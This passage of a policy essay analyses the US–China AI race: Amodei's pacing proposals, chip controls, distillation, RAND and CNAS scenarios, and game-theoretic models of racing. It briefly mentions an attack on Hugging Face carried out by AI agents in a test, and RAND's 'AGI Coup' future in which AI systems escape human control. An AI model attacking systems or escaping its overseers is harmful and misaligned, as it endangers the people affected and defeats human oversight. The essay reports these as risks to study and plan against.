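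In May, Anthropic wanted chip controls to keep the United States ahead, but in September Amodei wanted them partly to give the country room to slow down. He kept this position in his next essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published in November, where he says the United States should seek coordination with China "while also holding the line on export controls".

The timing is a problem for this argument. Most estimates put Chinese models less than a year behind, so a delay of one or two years would more than erase the present lead if China kept its current pace. Measures that take three to five years to widen the lead would come too late for a danger that Amodei expects in 6 to 12 months. Even the 12-to-24-month lead that Anthropic hopes American companies will have in 2028 would barely cover such a delay, and they could end up in the neck-and-neck race that Anthropic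 warned about in May.

### Would slowing down use up the lead?

The lead would last longer if China slowed down too. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* argues that an American slowdown would slow China to some extent, because Chinese laboratories would have less to copy. They distil American models, buy training data after its price has fallen, and adopt techniques that American laboratories have already tested.

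The article puts China about six or seven months behind, and estimates that it would be 13 or 14 months behind if it could not follow the United States so closely. It relies on IFP's finding that the top American laboratories have about 16 times as much AI compute as the Chinese ones, even counting the chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. Based on how capabilities have grown with compute, IFP expects that advantage to produce a lead of about 13 months, and estimates that distillation closes about half of that gap.

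This is a much lower value for compute than the growth rate in *AI 2027* implies. If compute grows 3.4-fold a year, a project with a sixteenth of its rival's compute is about 27 months behind. By IFP's conversion, ending distillation completely would give the United States a lead of only 12 months, the bottom of Anthropic's 12-to-24-month range.

ChinaTalk considers two ways of slowing down. The first is to limit what laboratories use to make progress, such as compute or AI that automates research. ChinaTalk expects the United States to lose part of its lead this way, but probably not all of it. Each step up in capability takes several times as much compute, so a laboratory that gives up a large share of its chips loses less ground than one might expect.

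But this also means that limits on compute would gain little time. If a sixteenfold advantage is worth 13 months, each doubling of compute is worth a little over three, so American laboratories that gave up half their compute would slow themselves by about three months. To gain a year, they would have to give up more than nine-tenths of it, which would erase nearly all of their advantage over China. Limits on automated research might work better, because they would slow a laboratory without taking away its chips.

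The second way is for laboratories to keep building at full speed but wait longer before releasing each model. In ChinaTalk's example, following the United States is worth six months of progress to Chinese laboratories. If American laboratories held their models back for another six months, Chinese laboratories would lose about six months of new models to learn from, and the real gap might hardly change.

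Release delays would give outsiders more time to test models and fix software before criminals could use the models. Delays would do less about the dangers that worry Amodei most, since AI systems could keep speeding up research inside the company. A later release date also would not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, because it came from agents in a test.

*America First*, another reply to Amodei, reaches a similar conclusion. It suggests that American laboratories might be able to coordinate to slow the frontier and still stay ahead, though it admits that this is speculation. It proposes measuring how much of each foreign model depends on the public capabilities of American ones. IFP's estimate is a first attempt at this kind of measurement, but it relies on a few pieces of evidence, such as DeepSeek's experiments with distilling its R1 model.

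China also seems to be closest behind the United States in agentic coding, in which a model writes and tests software by itself. According to ChinaTalk, Anthropic reported that the Chinese company MiniMax accounted for about 13 million of the 16 million exchanges Anthropic detected in an early set of campaigns, and that MiniMax concentrated on agentic coding. AI research is mostly software work, so the American lead may be narrowest in the skill that matters most for automating that research. The United States may therefore have less time to wait safely than its average lead of seven months suggests.

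Anthropic's plan to stop distillation complicates this further. It and OpenAI now hide their models' full reasoning, and Anthropic says early evidence suggests that its measures have cut the data that distillers collect by 90–99%. If that lasts, the American lead should grow. But Chinese laboratories would then depend less on American progress, so an American slowdown would do less to slow them. The United States might have a lead of 13 months instead of seven, but each month of delay would shorten it by closer to a full month.

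### Who would decide to slow down?

In *AI 2027*, the US government is already considering how much control to take of OpenBrain before the story splits. After OpenBrain shows Agent-2 to the government, a staff member gives the president options ranging from doing nothing new to nationalising the company. The president listens to technology industry advisers, who say nationalisation would "kill the goose that lays the golden eggs". He adds security requirements to OpenBrain's military contract and otherwise leaves the company alone.

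OpenBrain also has the problem that Aschenbrenner saw for any company that pauses alone. Its closest American competitor starts the story only three months behind, half of OpenBrain's lead over DeepCent in mid-2026.

The same problem exists outside the story. Homeland Security News Wire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* points out that Anthropic and OpenAI both want to dominate the market before going public, which could raise tens or hundreds of billions of dollars. It questions whether commercial rivals can restrain themselves, citing the Boeing 737 Max. Under pressure to catch up with Airbus, Boeing hid the aircraft's limitations, and people died.

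A larger lead over China would not remove this pressure. In May, Anthropic blamed a close race with Chinese labs for making companies less careful, but in his September essay Amodei also warns of "a race to the bottom, spurred by commercial incentives". If Chinese models were two years behind, Anthropic and OpenAI would still compete for the same customers and investors.

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei about commercial incentives and concludes that the companies should not be trusted to set the pace. He notes that Anthropic is winning the race, is preparing to sell shares, and boasts of a potential market of $30 trillion. A slowdown designed by the leading company could protect its position, even if Amodei is sincere.

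The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes Amodei as saying that companies should set standards together while governments work on regulation, because laws take time and AI is advancing very quickly. He thinks outside evaluators would make it possible to check whether companies keep their promises. He also accepts that companies need government support for some kinds of coordination that are legally difficult.

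Amodei's November essay relies more on the government. He wants legislation that requires risk assessments, testing and audits, and embedded evaluators. The law would also control the pace of frontier progress and set speed limits that prevent full recursive self-improvement, which *Superintelligence Strategy* calls an intelligence recursion. Such a law would bind every American company. It would also answer much of Karpf's objection if Congress, rather than the companies, chose the limits.

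Critics also doubt that Anthropic can slow the race while trying to lead it. Amodei argues that a company can start a "race to the top", in which others copy its safety practices to attract staff and customers. Mowshowitz (2026) replies in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic also encourages others to race towards superintelligence. Amodei concedes that being ahead speeds up the field, and that a company in second place can still set an example, though a less powerful one. He says Anthropic has often given up revenue or large parts of its lead for its mission. Mowshowitz accepts that Anthropic sometimes makes sacrifices to do the right thing, but says that at other times it doesn't.

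Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that three of Amodei's competitors, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, expressed support for his September proposal. President Trump did not, and said the United States had to keep its lead over China because "whoever wins AI wins".

Trump's response shows a weakness in the claim that a lead gives the country time to work on safety. Amodei thinks the country can use some of its lead for that purpose, but Trump wants to protect the lead. More chips would lengthen it without making Trump more willing to slow down. A government that believes it is winning may also see less need for caution. A lead provides time for safety only if someone with authority over all the leading American companies decides in advance how much of it to give up, and on what evidence.

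### Would tighter controls make China less willing to cooperate?

Anthropic says productive talks with China are most likely when the United States has a large lead in capabilities. It reasons that a stronger country has more influence, and that China shares an interest in avoiding accidents and misuse. It gives no example of a lead that produced an agreement.

Bauschard warns that a huge American lead could make Beijing think it is running out of time to act, and the Cairo Review raises the same concern about Taiwan. In *AI 2027*, some Communist Party members respond to the West's advantage in chips by discussing a blockade or invasion of the island.

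China's public reaction to Amodei's first essay was hostile. Alberto quotes the *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper, which called the plan an attempt to hold back Chinese AI through "technological barriers and regulatory monopolies". Amodei had asked for both cooperation and stricter chip controls in the essay, so Beijing could easily present the safety proposals as another way to keep China behind.

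Amodei has long argued that export controls are compatible with avoiding a race. In an earlier interview with ChinaTalk, he said the two aims "aren't really opposed" and that he worried about the United States and China being equally matched. Mowshowitz, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, a response to a different Amodei essay, also supports the controls but thinks aggressively adversarial language makes good outcomes less likely.

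Chip controls don't seem to rule out every kind of cooperation. In September 2026, almost four years after the first major controls, the White House announced a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. But a hotline requires very little of either side, so it doesn't show that China would accept limits on its own AI development while the United States was restricting its supply of chips.

Amodei expects agreement to become harder as the terms become more demanding. According to Kumari, the possibilities he describes start with banning certain dangerous uses of AI or testing models for acute risks. The two countries might then create a global standards body and eventually limit the speed of recursive self-improvement. Like Aschenbrenner, Amodei thinks the temptation to cheat would make a broad agreement to slow AI development much harder.

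Washington would also need something to offer China. Anthropic expects the lead to give the United States leverage, but China most obviously wants better chips, and Amodei doesn't want to relax the controls on them. Mowshowitz reports that Amodei's November essay supports three more bills to restrain China (Match, AI Overwatch and Chip Security). China might still accept a ban on using AI to design biological weapons, since that would protect its own people. It has less reason to accept a general slowdown that would leave it permanently behind.

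Kumari also reports that Amodei would accept a deal only with strong verification, or with terms so limited that a country could not gain an existential military advantage by breaking them. A large American lead helps meet the second condition for the United States, because China could cheat for several months and still be behind. But the same lead makes American cheating more dangerous for China, so Washington would probably have to let Chinese inspectors check how American laboratories were using their much larger stock of chips.

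## What do RAND and CNAS conclude when the lead is left uncertain?

RAND and CNAS don't claim to know how large the American lead is or how long it will last, so they can't tell Washington how many months it could devote to safety without losing the lead. Amodei wants a lead in order to have that time. RAND and CNAS mostly recommend measures that should help whether the lead is large or small, such as tracking AI progress in both countries and opening lines of communication with Beijing.

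Four RAND and CNAS reports treat the chip lead differently. Pavel and colleagues make it one of several assumptions that vary between scenarios. Predd and colleagues describe the Chinese effort in their crisis game by its budget and deadline, not by its chips. *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) assumes that the two countries are equal, so its model has no lead. CNAS wants the United States to keep its technology out of Chinese AI, but its advice doesn't depend on a lead of any particular size.

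### RAND's eight futures

Pavel and colleagues sort their futures by how many actors develop AGI and who gains power from it. They call development centralised if one actor is clearly ahead and decentralised if several are close together. In *AI 2027*, centralisation instead means pooling one country's chips. If China pooled all its chips and finished level with the United States, Pavel and colleagues would still call development decentralised.

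| Result | Several actors develop AGI | One actor leads |
|---|---|---|
| The United States gains power | Multilateral Coalition of Democracies Leads | The New '90s |
| US adversaries gain power | Cold War 2 | Authoritarian Advantage |
| Both lose power | The Wild Frontier | The AGI Coup |
| AGI development halts | The Corked Bottle | Mushroom Cloud Computing |

Chips matter much more in some of these futures than in others. In Authoritarian Advantage, China wins by using AI more widely and coping better with the disruption. In The AGI Coup, AI systems escape human control, so it hardly matters which country had more compute. In The Corked Bottle, an AI accident leads to a treaty that both countries partly evade.

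In the Cold War 2 scenario, the United States and China each try and fail to keep chips and research from the other, and they end up with roughly equal AGI. AGI remains so expensive that only large companies and states can build it. Pavel and colleagues count the rough parity as a gain for China because the United States loses its clear economic and military edge.

In The New '90s, the American government takes direct control of AI development because AI proves better at finding security flaws than at fixing them. American companies and the government produce advanced chips on a large scale, and the country depends much less on other countries. Rivals build AGI more than a year after the United States and are years behind in using it.

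Pavel and colleagues suggest several possible reasons for this delay. Export controls might keep China from gathering enough compute, better security might prevent theft, or foreign laboratories might not find a way to manage with fewer chips. They present these as alternatives, but the United States would probably need all three. Even if China were short of chips, it could steal the finished model and run it. Better security wouldn't help much if Chinese laboratories could train an equivalent model on the chips they already had.

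The future that follows from a given lead also depends on how much compute AGI requires. Suppose the leading American project has 7 million H100 equivalents and the leading Chinese project has 1 million.

| Compute needed to build AGI | Who can build it | Closest RAND future |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 H100e | Both countries and many smaller groups | The Wild Frontier |
| 500,000 H100e | Both countries | Cold War 2 |
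| 5 million H100e | Only the United States | The New '90s |

The US lead is seven to one in every row, but it delays Chinese AGI only in the last. If Chinese compute grows 3.4-fold a year, the rate Dean expects for the leading company, China will have the 5 million H100e it needs in about 16 months. That fits the delay of more than a year in The New '90s. Better algorithms would shorten the delay by reducing the compute needed.

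If AGI needed only 500,000 H100e, the United States would still have seven times as many chips to run it on. Hendrycks and colleagues expect such an advantage to bring more power. The Cold War 2 scenario still ends in rough parity, and Pavel and colleagues explain this only by saying that advances in AI had a "leveling effect".

The same export controls also lead to very different results. In The New '90s they may help the United States win. In The Wild Frontier they fail because other producers soon learn to make advanced chips. In Mushroom Cloud Computing they help cause a war, because China comes to fear economic strangulation and permanent inferiority and may try to take Taiwan. Pavel and colleagues compare these fears with Japan's reasons for attacking Pearl Harbor. Pavel and colleagues give no probabilities, so a policymaker can't tell from these scenarios whether tighter controls are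 worth the risk.

The experts Pavel and colleagues interviewed generally agreed that the United States led and China came second, but they disagreed about which policies would widen the lead. The researchers also leave open whether being first matters, because a close follower might get most of the benefits or might have too little compute to catch up.

Even with the lead left uncertain, RAND and CNAS conclude that investment in American research and talent helps in several of the better futures, as do alliances built around shared rules for AGI. They think the United States may need reliable safety methods whichever future comes about.

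### The Two Moonshots exercise

Two Moonshots is one of a series of crisis games. According to a RAND report on another game in the series, the players play members of the National Security Council's Principals Committee, a group of the president's most senior security advisers. A facilitator plays the National Security Advisor.

Girven, who describes the wider series for RAND, says the players include policymakers, researchers, technologists and industry leaders. RAND had run 52 two-hour sessions with nine scenarios, totaling more than 1,400 player-hours, or about 13 players a session. If the six sessions of Two Moonshots were typical, about 80 people took part in them.

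In the first stage of the crisis, American intelligence agencies report that the Chinese Communist Party has decided to spend $200 billion to reach AGI within 12 months. In the second, a leading American AI company asks the government for support because its system has passed a performance threshold that the company says is AGI. If the Chinese schedule and the company's claim are both believable, the United States seems to be up to a year ahead.

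Predd and colleagues found that players spent much of their time debating whether to believe these claims, and also discussed what was holding American companies back. Players often recommended more investment and looser energy regulations, and some suggested giving laboratories access to sensitive or even classified data. They considered ways to slow China's programme, and some preferred to seek an understanding with Beijing.

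Players' recommendations depended heavily on what they feared. Those who worried most about falling behind wanted to speed up American AI or counter China's. Those who worried more about AI's danger to humanity would accept a smaller American advantage in exchange for an agreement with China. Players who thought the first country to reach AGI would gain a lasting advantage were more willing to take aggressive steps and bypass normal government procedures.

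Figures on chip output and prices would have helped players judge the Chinese programme. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026. At $20,000 each, the figure Epoch assumed in its price comparison, they would cost $30 billion. Chips make up 50–60% of the cost of a data centre, so complete data centres for them might cost $50 billion to $60 billion. Even if China announced a $200 billion budget, it couldn't spend most of it on Huawei chips within a year. To meet its deadline, it would have to rely on chips it already had or find more abroad.

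The players reached opposite recommendations, but because they all faced the same crisis, their disagreement doesn't show how much the chip lead matters to them. RAND could test this by telling some groups that China had half of America's compute and others that it had a tenth. If players who feared a Chinese victory still wanted to accelerate when told China had a tenth, better estimates of the lead would do little to change their advice.

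Predd and colleagues emphasise that the government needs to understand leading AI systems in both countries and have a way of working with the companies that build them. Both would be useful whatever the size of the lead. Officials need to be able to tell whether a company has built AGI in order to judge how far ahead of China it is.

### A race between equals

Abraham and colleagues use game theory to ask why two countries might race even if both would be better off going slowly. Each country either keeps a baseline pace, taking time to reduce risks, or accelerates without taking that time. Both choose at the same time, without knowing the other's choice. One of them always reaches AGI in the model, so cooperating means racing more carefully rather than stopping.

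In the model, the first country to reach AGI receives *A*, and the second receives a smaller amount, *B*. If either country accelerates, both lose *c* because of the added danger of misuse, war or loss of control. If both choose the same pace, each has a 50% chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the other's chance falls to *x*.

Abraham and colleagues give formulas without numbers, so the values in this example are illustrative. Being first is worth 100, being second is worth 20, and the added danger subtracts 10. A country that stays careful while its rival accelerates has a 20% chance of being first. If both are careful, each can expect half of 100 plus half of 20, or 60. A country that accelerates alone can expect 80% of 100 plus 20% of 20, minus 10, or 74. In the table, the first number in each pair is the American payoff and the second is the Chinese payoff.

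| | China is careful | China accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| **The United States is careful** | 60, 60 | 26, 74 |
| **The United States accelerates** | 74, 26 | 50, 50 |

The United States and China face a prisoner's dilemma. The United States does better by accelerating whatever China does, receiving 50 instead of 26 if China accelerates and 74 instead of 60 if it doesn't. China faces the same payoffs, so both accelerate and receive 50, although both would have received 60 if neither had accelerated.

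Before counting the danger, accelerating alone is worth (0.5 − *x*) × (*A* − *B*), which here is 0.3 × 80, or 24. The dilemma lasts as long as this gain is larger than *c*. Several changes could end it:

- If the countries agreed to share the benefits of AGI, second place might be worth 70 instead of 20. The gain from accelerating alone would fall to 9, less than the danger it causes.
- If skipping precautions gave a country only a 60% chance of being first, the gain would be 8.
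- If both governments came to believe that the danger would cost them more than 24, neither would want to accelerate first.

Even then, cooperation wouldn't be automatic. Suppose both countries count the danger as a loss of 30. If its rival is careful, a country now gets 60 by being careful too and 54 by accelerating. If its rival accelerates, it gets only 6 by staying careful and 30 by accelerating too. Being careful therefore gains it 6 in the first case and loses it 24 in the second, so it should be careful only if it is at least 80% sure that its rival will be (24 / (24 + 6)). Abraham and colleagues recommend ways for the countries to verify each other's behaviour for this reason.

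In a second version of the game, the countries choose again in each round until one of them reaches AGI, so they can punish cheating. Both stay careful until one accelerates, after which both accelerate for good. AI also brings each country some returns before AGI arrives. If those returns are the same at either pace, then with the original numbers, cooperation holds as long as the chance of AGI arriving in a given round is below 42% (10 divided by 24).

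A round can represent the time a country takes to notice that its rival has accelerated. If AGI has a 60% chance of arriving within a year, cooperation fails when cheating takes a year to detect. It can hold if each country can detect cheating within three months, because the chance of AGI arriving before detection is then only about 20%. Faster detection would therefore help most when governments expect AGI soon.

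The model may make racing look more attractive than it is, because it assumes that the danger is the same whether one country accelerates or both do. If a second reckless project raised the penalty for that danger from 10 to 40, a country facing an accelerating rival would have a payoff of 20 if it joined the race and 26 if it stayed careful. Abraham and colleagues mention this possibility as a subject for later work.

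In *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, another RAND paper, Root (2026) models a game in which the countries can sabotage each other. Both would grow fastest if they cooperated, but each does better individually by choosing sabotage. Repeated play makes Root's game more competitive, whereas it can help the countries cooperate in Abraham and colleagues' game. Root also finds that shared dangers could create conditions for cooperation if the model accounts for how they accumulate.

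### What a head start would change

Abraham and colleagues don't examine unequal countries, but changing the odds gives an idea of what an American lead might do. The next table uses invented odds and keeps the difference between first and second place at 80 and the loss from the danger at 10.

| Starting position | US chance of being first at equal pace | If only the US accelerates | If only China accelerates | US gain from accelerating alone | China's gain from accelerating alone |
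|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 50% | 80% | 20% | 24 | 24 |
| Moderate US lead | 85% | 95% | 60% | 8 | 20 |
| Very large US lead | 97% | 99% | 90% | 1.6 | 5.6 |

With a moderate lead, the United States has little to gain by accelerating and would prefer that both countries be careful. China still gains 20 by accelerating, twice what it loses from the danger, so it accelerates. The United States must then accelerate to protect its lead, so a race starts even though only China was tempted to race.

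When one country has a very large lead, neither gains enough from accelerating to justify the danger. This gives some support to Anthropic's view that talks go best when the United States is far ahead. But the result depends on China being willing to come second. If China feared American domination so much that it valued the difference between first and second place at 200, it would gain 14 by accelerating alone, even from far behind, and so it would race.

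A head start in chips can therefore make cooperation easier or harder. Estimating the ratio wouldn't be enough to tell which, because the effect also depends on how much China could improve its chances by skipping precautions and what it expects to happen if it comes second. The United States can influence that expectation by what it offers, but a promise to share benefits works only if Beijing believes it.

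### CNAS's four phases

In *Superpowers and AGI*, Stokes also asks what the United States should do if China gets ahead. He divides the competition into four phases, and the table lists some of CNAS's recommendations by the phase in which they would matter most.

| Phase | Recommendation |
|---|---|
| Both countries are pursuing AGI | Keep American resources and technology out of Chinese AI, and track the inputs to AGI and the performance of leading systems |
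| One country is close to AGI | Hold an exercise on when and how the United States might stop China |
| One country has AGI and the other doesn't | Prepare to reverse engineer or steal the technology if China has it first |
| Both countries have AGI | Limit the reach of authoritarian digital infrastructure and offer other countries AI that is compatible with democracy |

CNAS also wants the United States to discuss AGI with its allies and with China. Stokes thinks rivalry and the need for coordination will always be in tension, and that officials should manage that tension rather than choose one side. He warns that the phases may be hard to tell apart if AGI arrives gradually or if nobody outside a laboratory can tell that it has arrived, so a government might plan for a Chinese breakthrough that has already happened.

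The chip lead matters most directly in the first phase, when better access to chips could help China catch up. It would also matter if China reached AGI first, since a Chinese laboratory with far less compute would probably have needed a much better algorithm to do so. If the United States copied that algorithm or the finished model, it could run about seven times as many copies as China, based on Epoch AI's estimate of where the chips are. Aschenbrenner fears that China will steal from the United States, but the chip lead makes such theft more attractive to the United States than to China.

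Preparing to steal Chinese AGI would also make it harder for Washington to object to Chinese theft and distillation, and to persuade Beijing that inspections were only for checking an agreement. An exercise on stopping China could have the same effect if Beijing learned of it. But attacking a Chinese data centre could start a war between nuclear powers, so it would still be better for officials to think through such an attack in an exercise than to consider it for the first time in a crisis.

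CNAS is also less sure than Aschenbrenner that the first country to build AGI would dominate. Stokes lists five ways AGI could change the balance of power: economic growth, influence over information, new weapons, loss of control, and its effects on politics. A country would have to turn its AGI into wealth or military strength, and AGI would have to do useful work more cheaply than the alternatives. Chips affect that cost. If AGI could do an engineer's job but needed $500,000 of computing a year, few companies would use it.

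CNAS recommends balancing near-term and long-term investments in AI and helping society adjust to the disruption AGI may cause. China treats AGI as one of several AI priorities, so the United States could win a race to AGI and still fall behind in the everyday use of weaker AI systems.

### Should the reports have given numbers?

Readers can't easily check advice that fits every possible lead. *AI 2027* forecast China's share of compute, and later data suggest its figure was too high. When it came out, it also named 2027 as the most likely year for AGI, although its authors' median estimates were somewhat later. Readers can learn from such errors, but the eight RAND futures contain no forecast that anyone could check this way.

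Leaving out numbers also makes hard choices look easier. Almost everyone can agree to balance near-term and long-term investments, but a government with a fixed budget has to decide how much to spend on each, and that depends on when it expects AGI and how large its lead is.

RAND and CNAS have good reasons for caution. In *On the Geopolitics of AGI*, Mitre and Predd call the threshold for AGI unknown and possibly unknowable. Contributors to a discussion published by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS, 2026) gave widely varying dates for AGI, but several noted that experts now expect it sooner than they used to, which strengthens the case for planning early. The contributors also warned against treating the competition with China as a simple race between equals, which is how Abraham and colleagues model it. CNAS promotes an article from The Dispatch (2025) that calls for humility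 about proposals as different as an AGI Manhattan Project and military preemption, because nobody knows whether AGI is possible.

Relying on a precise number can also create false confidence. Estimates of China's share of world compute range from about 5% to 15%, depending on the year and on whether they include smuggled and rented chips. A plan that works only if the share is 5% would be poor, even if 5% were the best single estimate.

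Pavel and colleagues draw on RAND's methods for making decisions under deep uncertainty, which are used to find policies that perform acceptably in many futures. Securing American laboratories looks good by that standard because it helps both in The New '90s, where theft could end the American lead, and in The Wild Frontier, where stolen models spread to criminals. Chip controls do less well because they help in some futures but contribute to war in another. Frelinger and Mueller reason similarly when they propose preparing the country for a rival's advances "regardless of the course" AGI takes.

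But a cautious policy is also a bet on the size of the lead. Suppose that racing for dominance is worth 100 if the American lead is large and 20 if it is small, while preparing for both cases is worth 80 if the lead is large and 70 if it is small. Racing is then better only if the chance of a large lead is above about 71%. An official who chooses to prepare has judged that the chance is lower than that, or has decided that a bad outcome would be too terrible to risk. If officials stated this judgement openly, others could challenge it.

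RAND could make its advice more specific with a method it already has. Pavel and colleagues draw on assumption-based planning, in which analysts identify a plan's assumptions and choose signposts that would show when they no longer hold. Pavel and colleagues identify the assumptions behind each future but set no numerical thresholds. For example, a plan that relied on a large chip lead could require a review if Huawei's yearly output passed 10% of Nvidia's, or if Chinese models stayed within three months of American ones for a year. CNAS's proposal to track the inputs to AGI would provide the data.

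In *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates*, RAND researchers Predd, Baker and colleagues (2026) hope to turn polarised arguments into specific strategies, including a security system that keeps relations between rival countries stable enough to build on. They could do this without predicting the exact size of the chip lead, but they would have to say what size of lead would change their advice.
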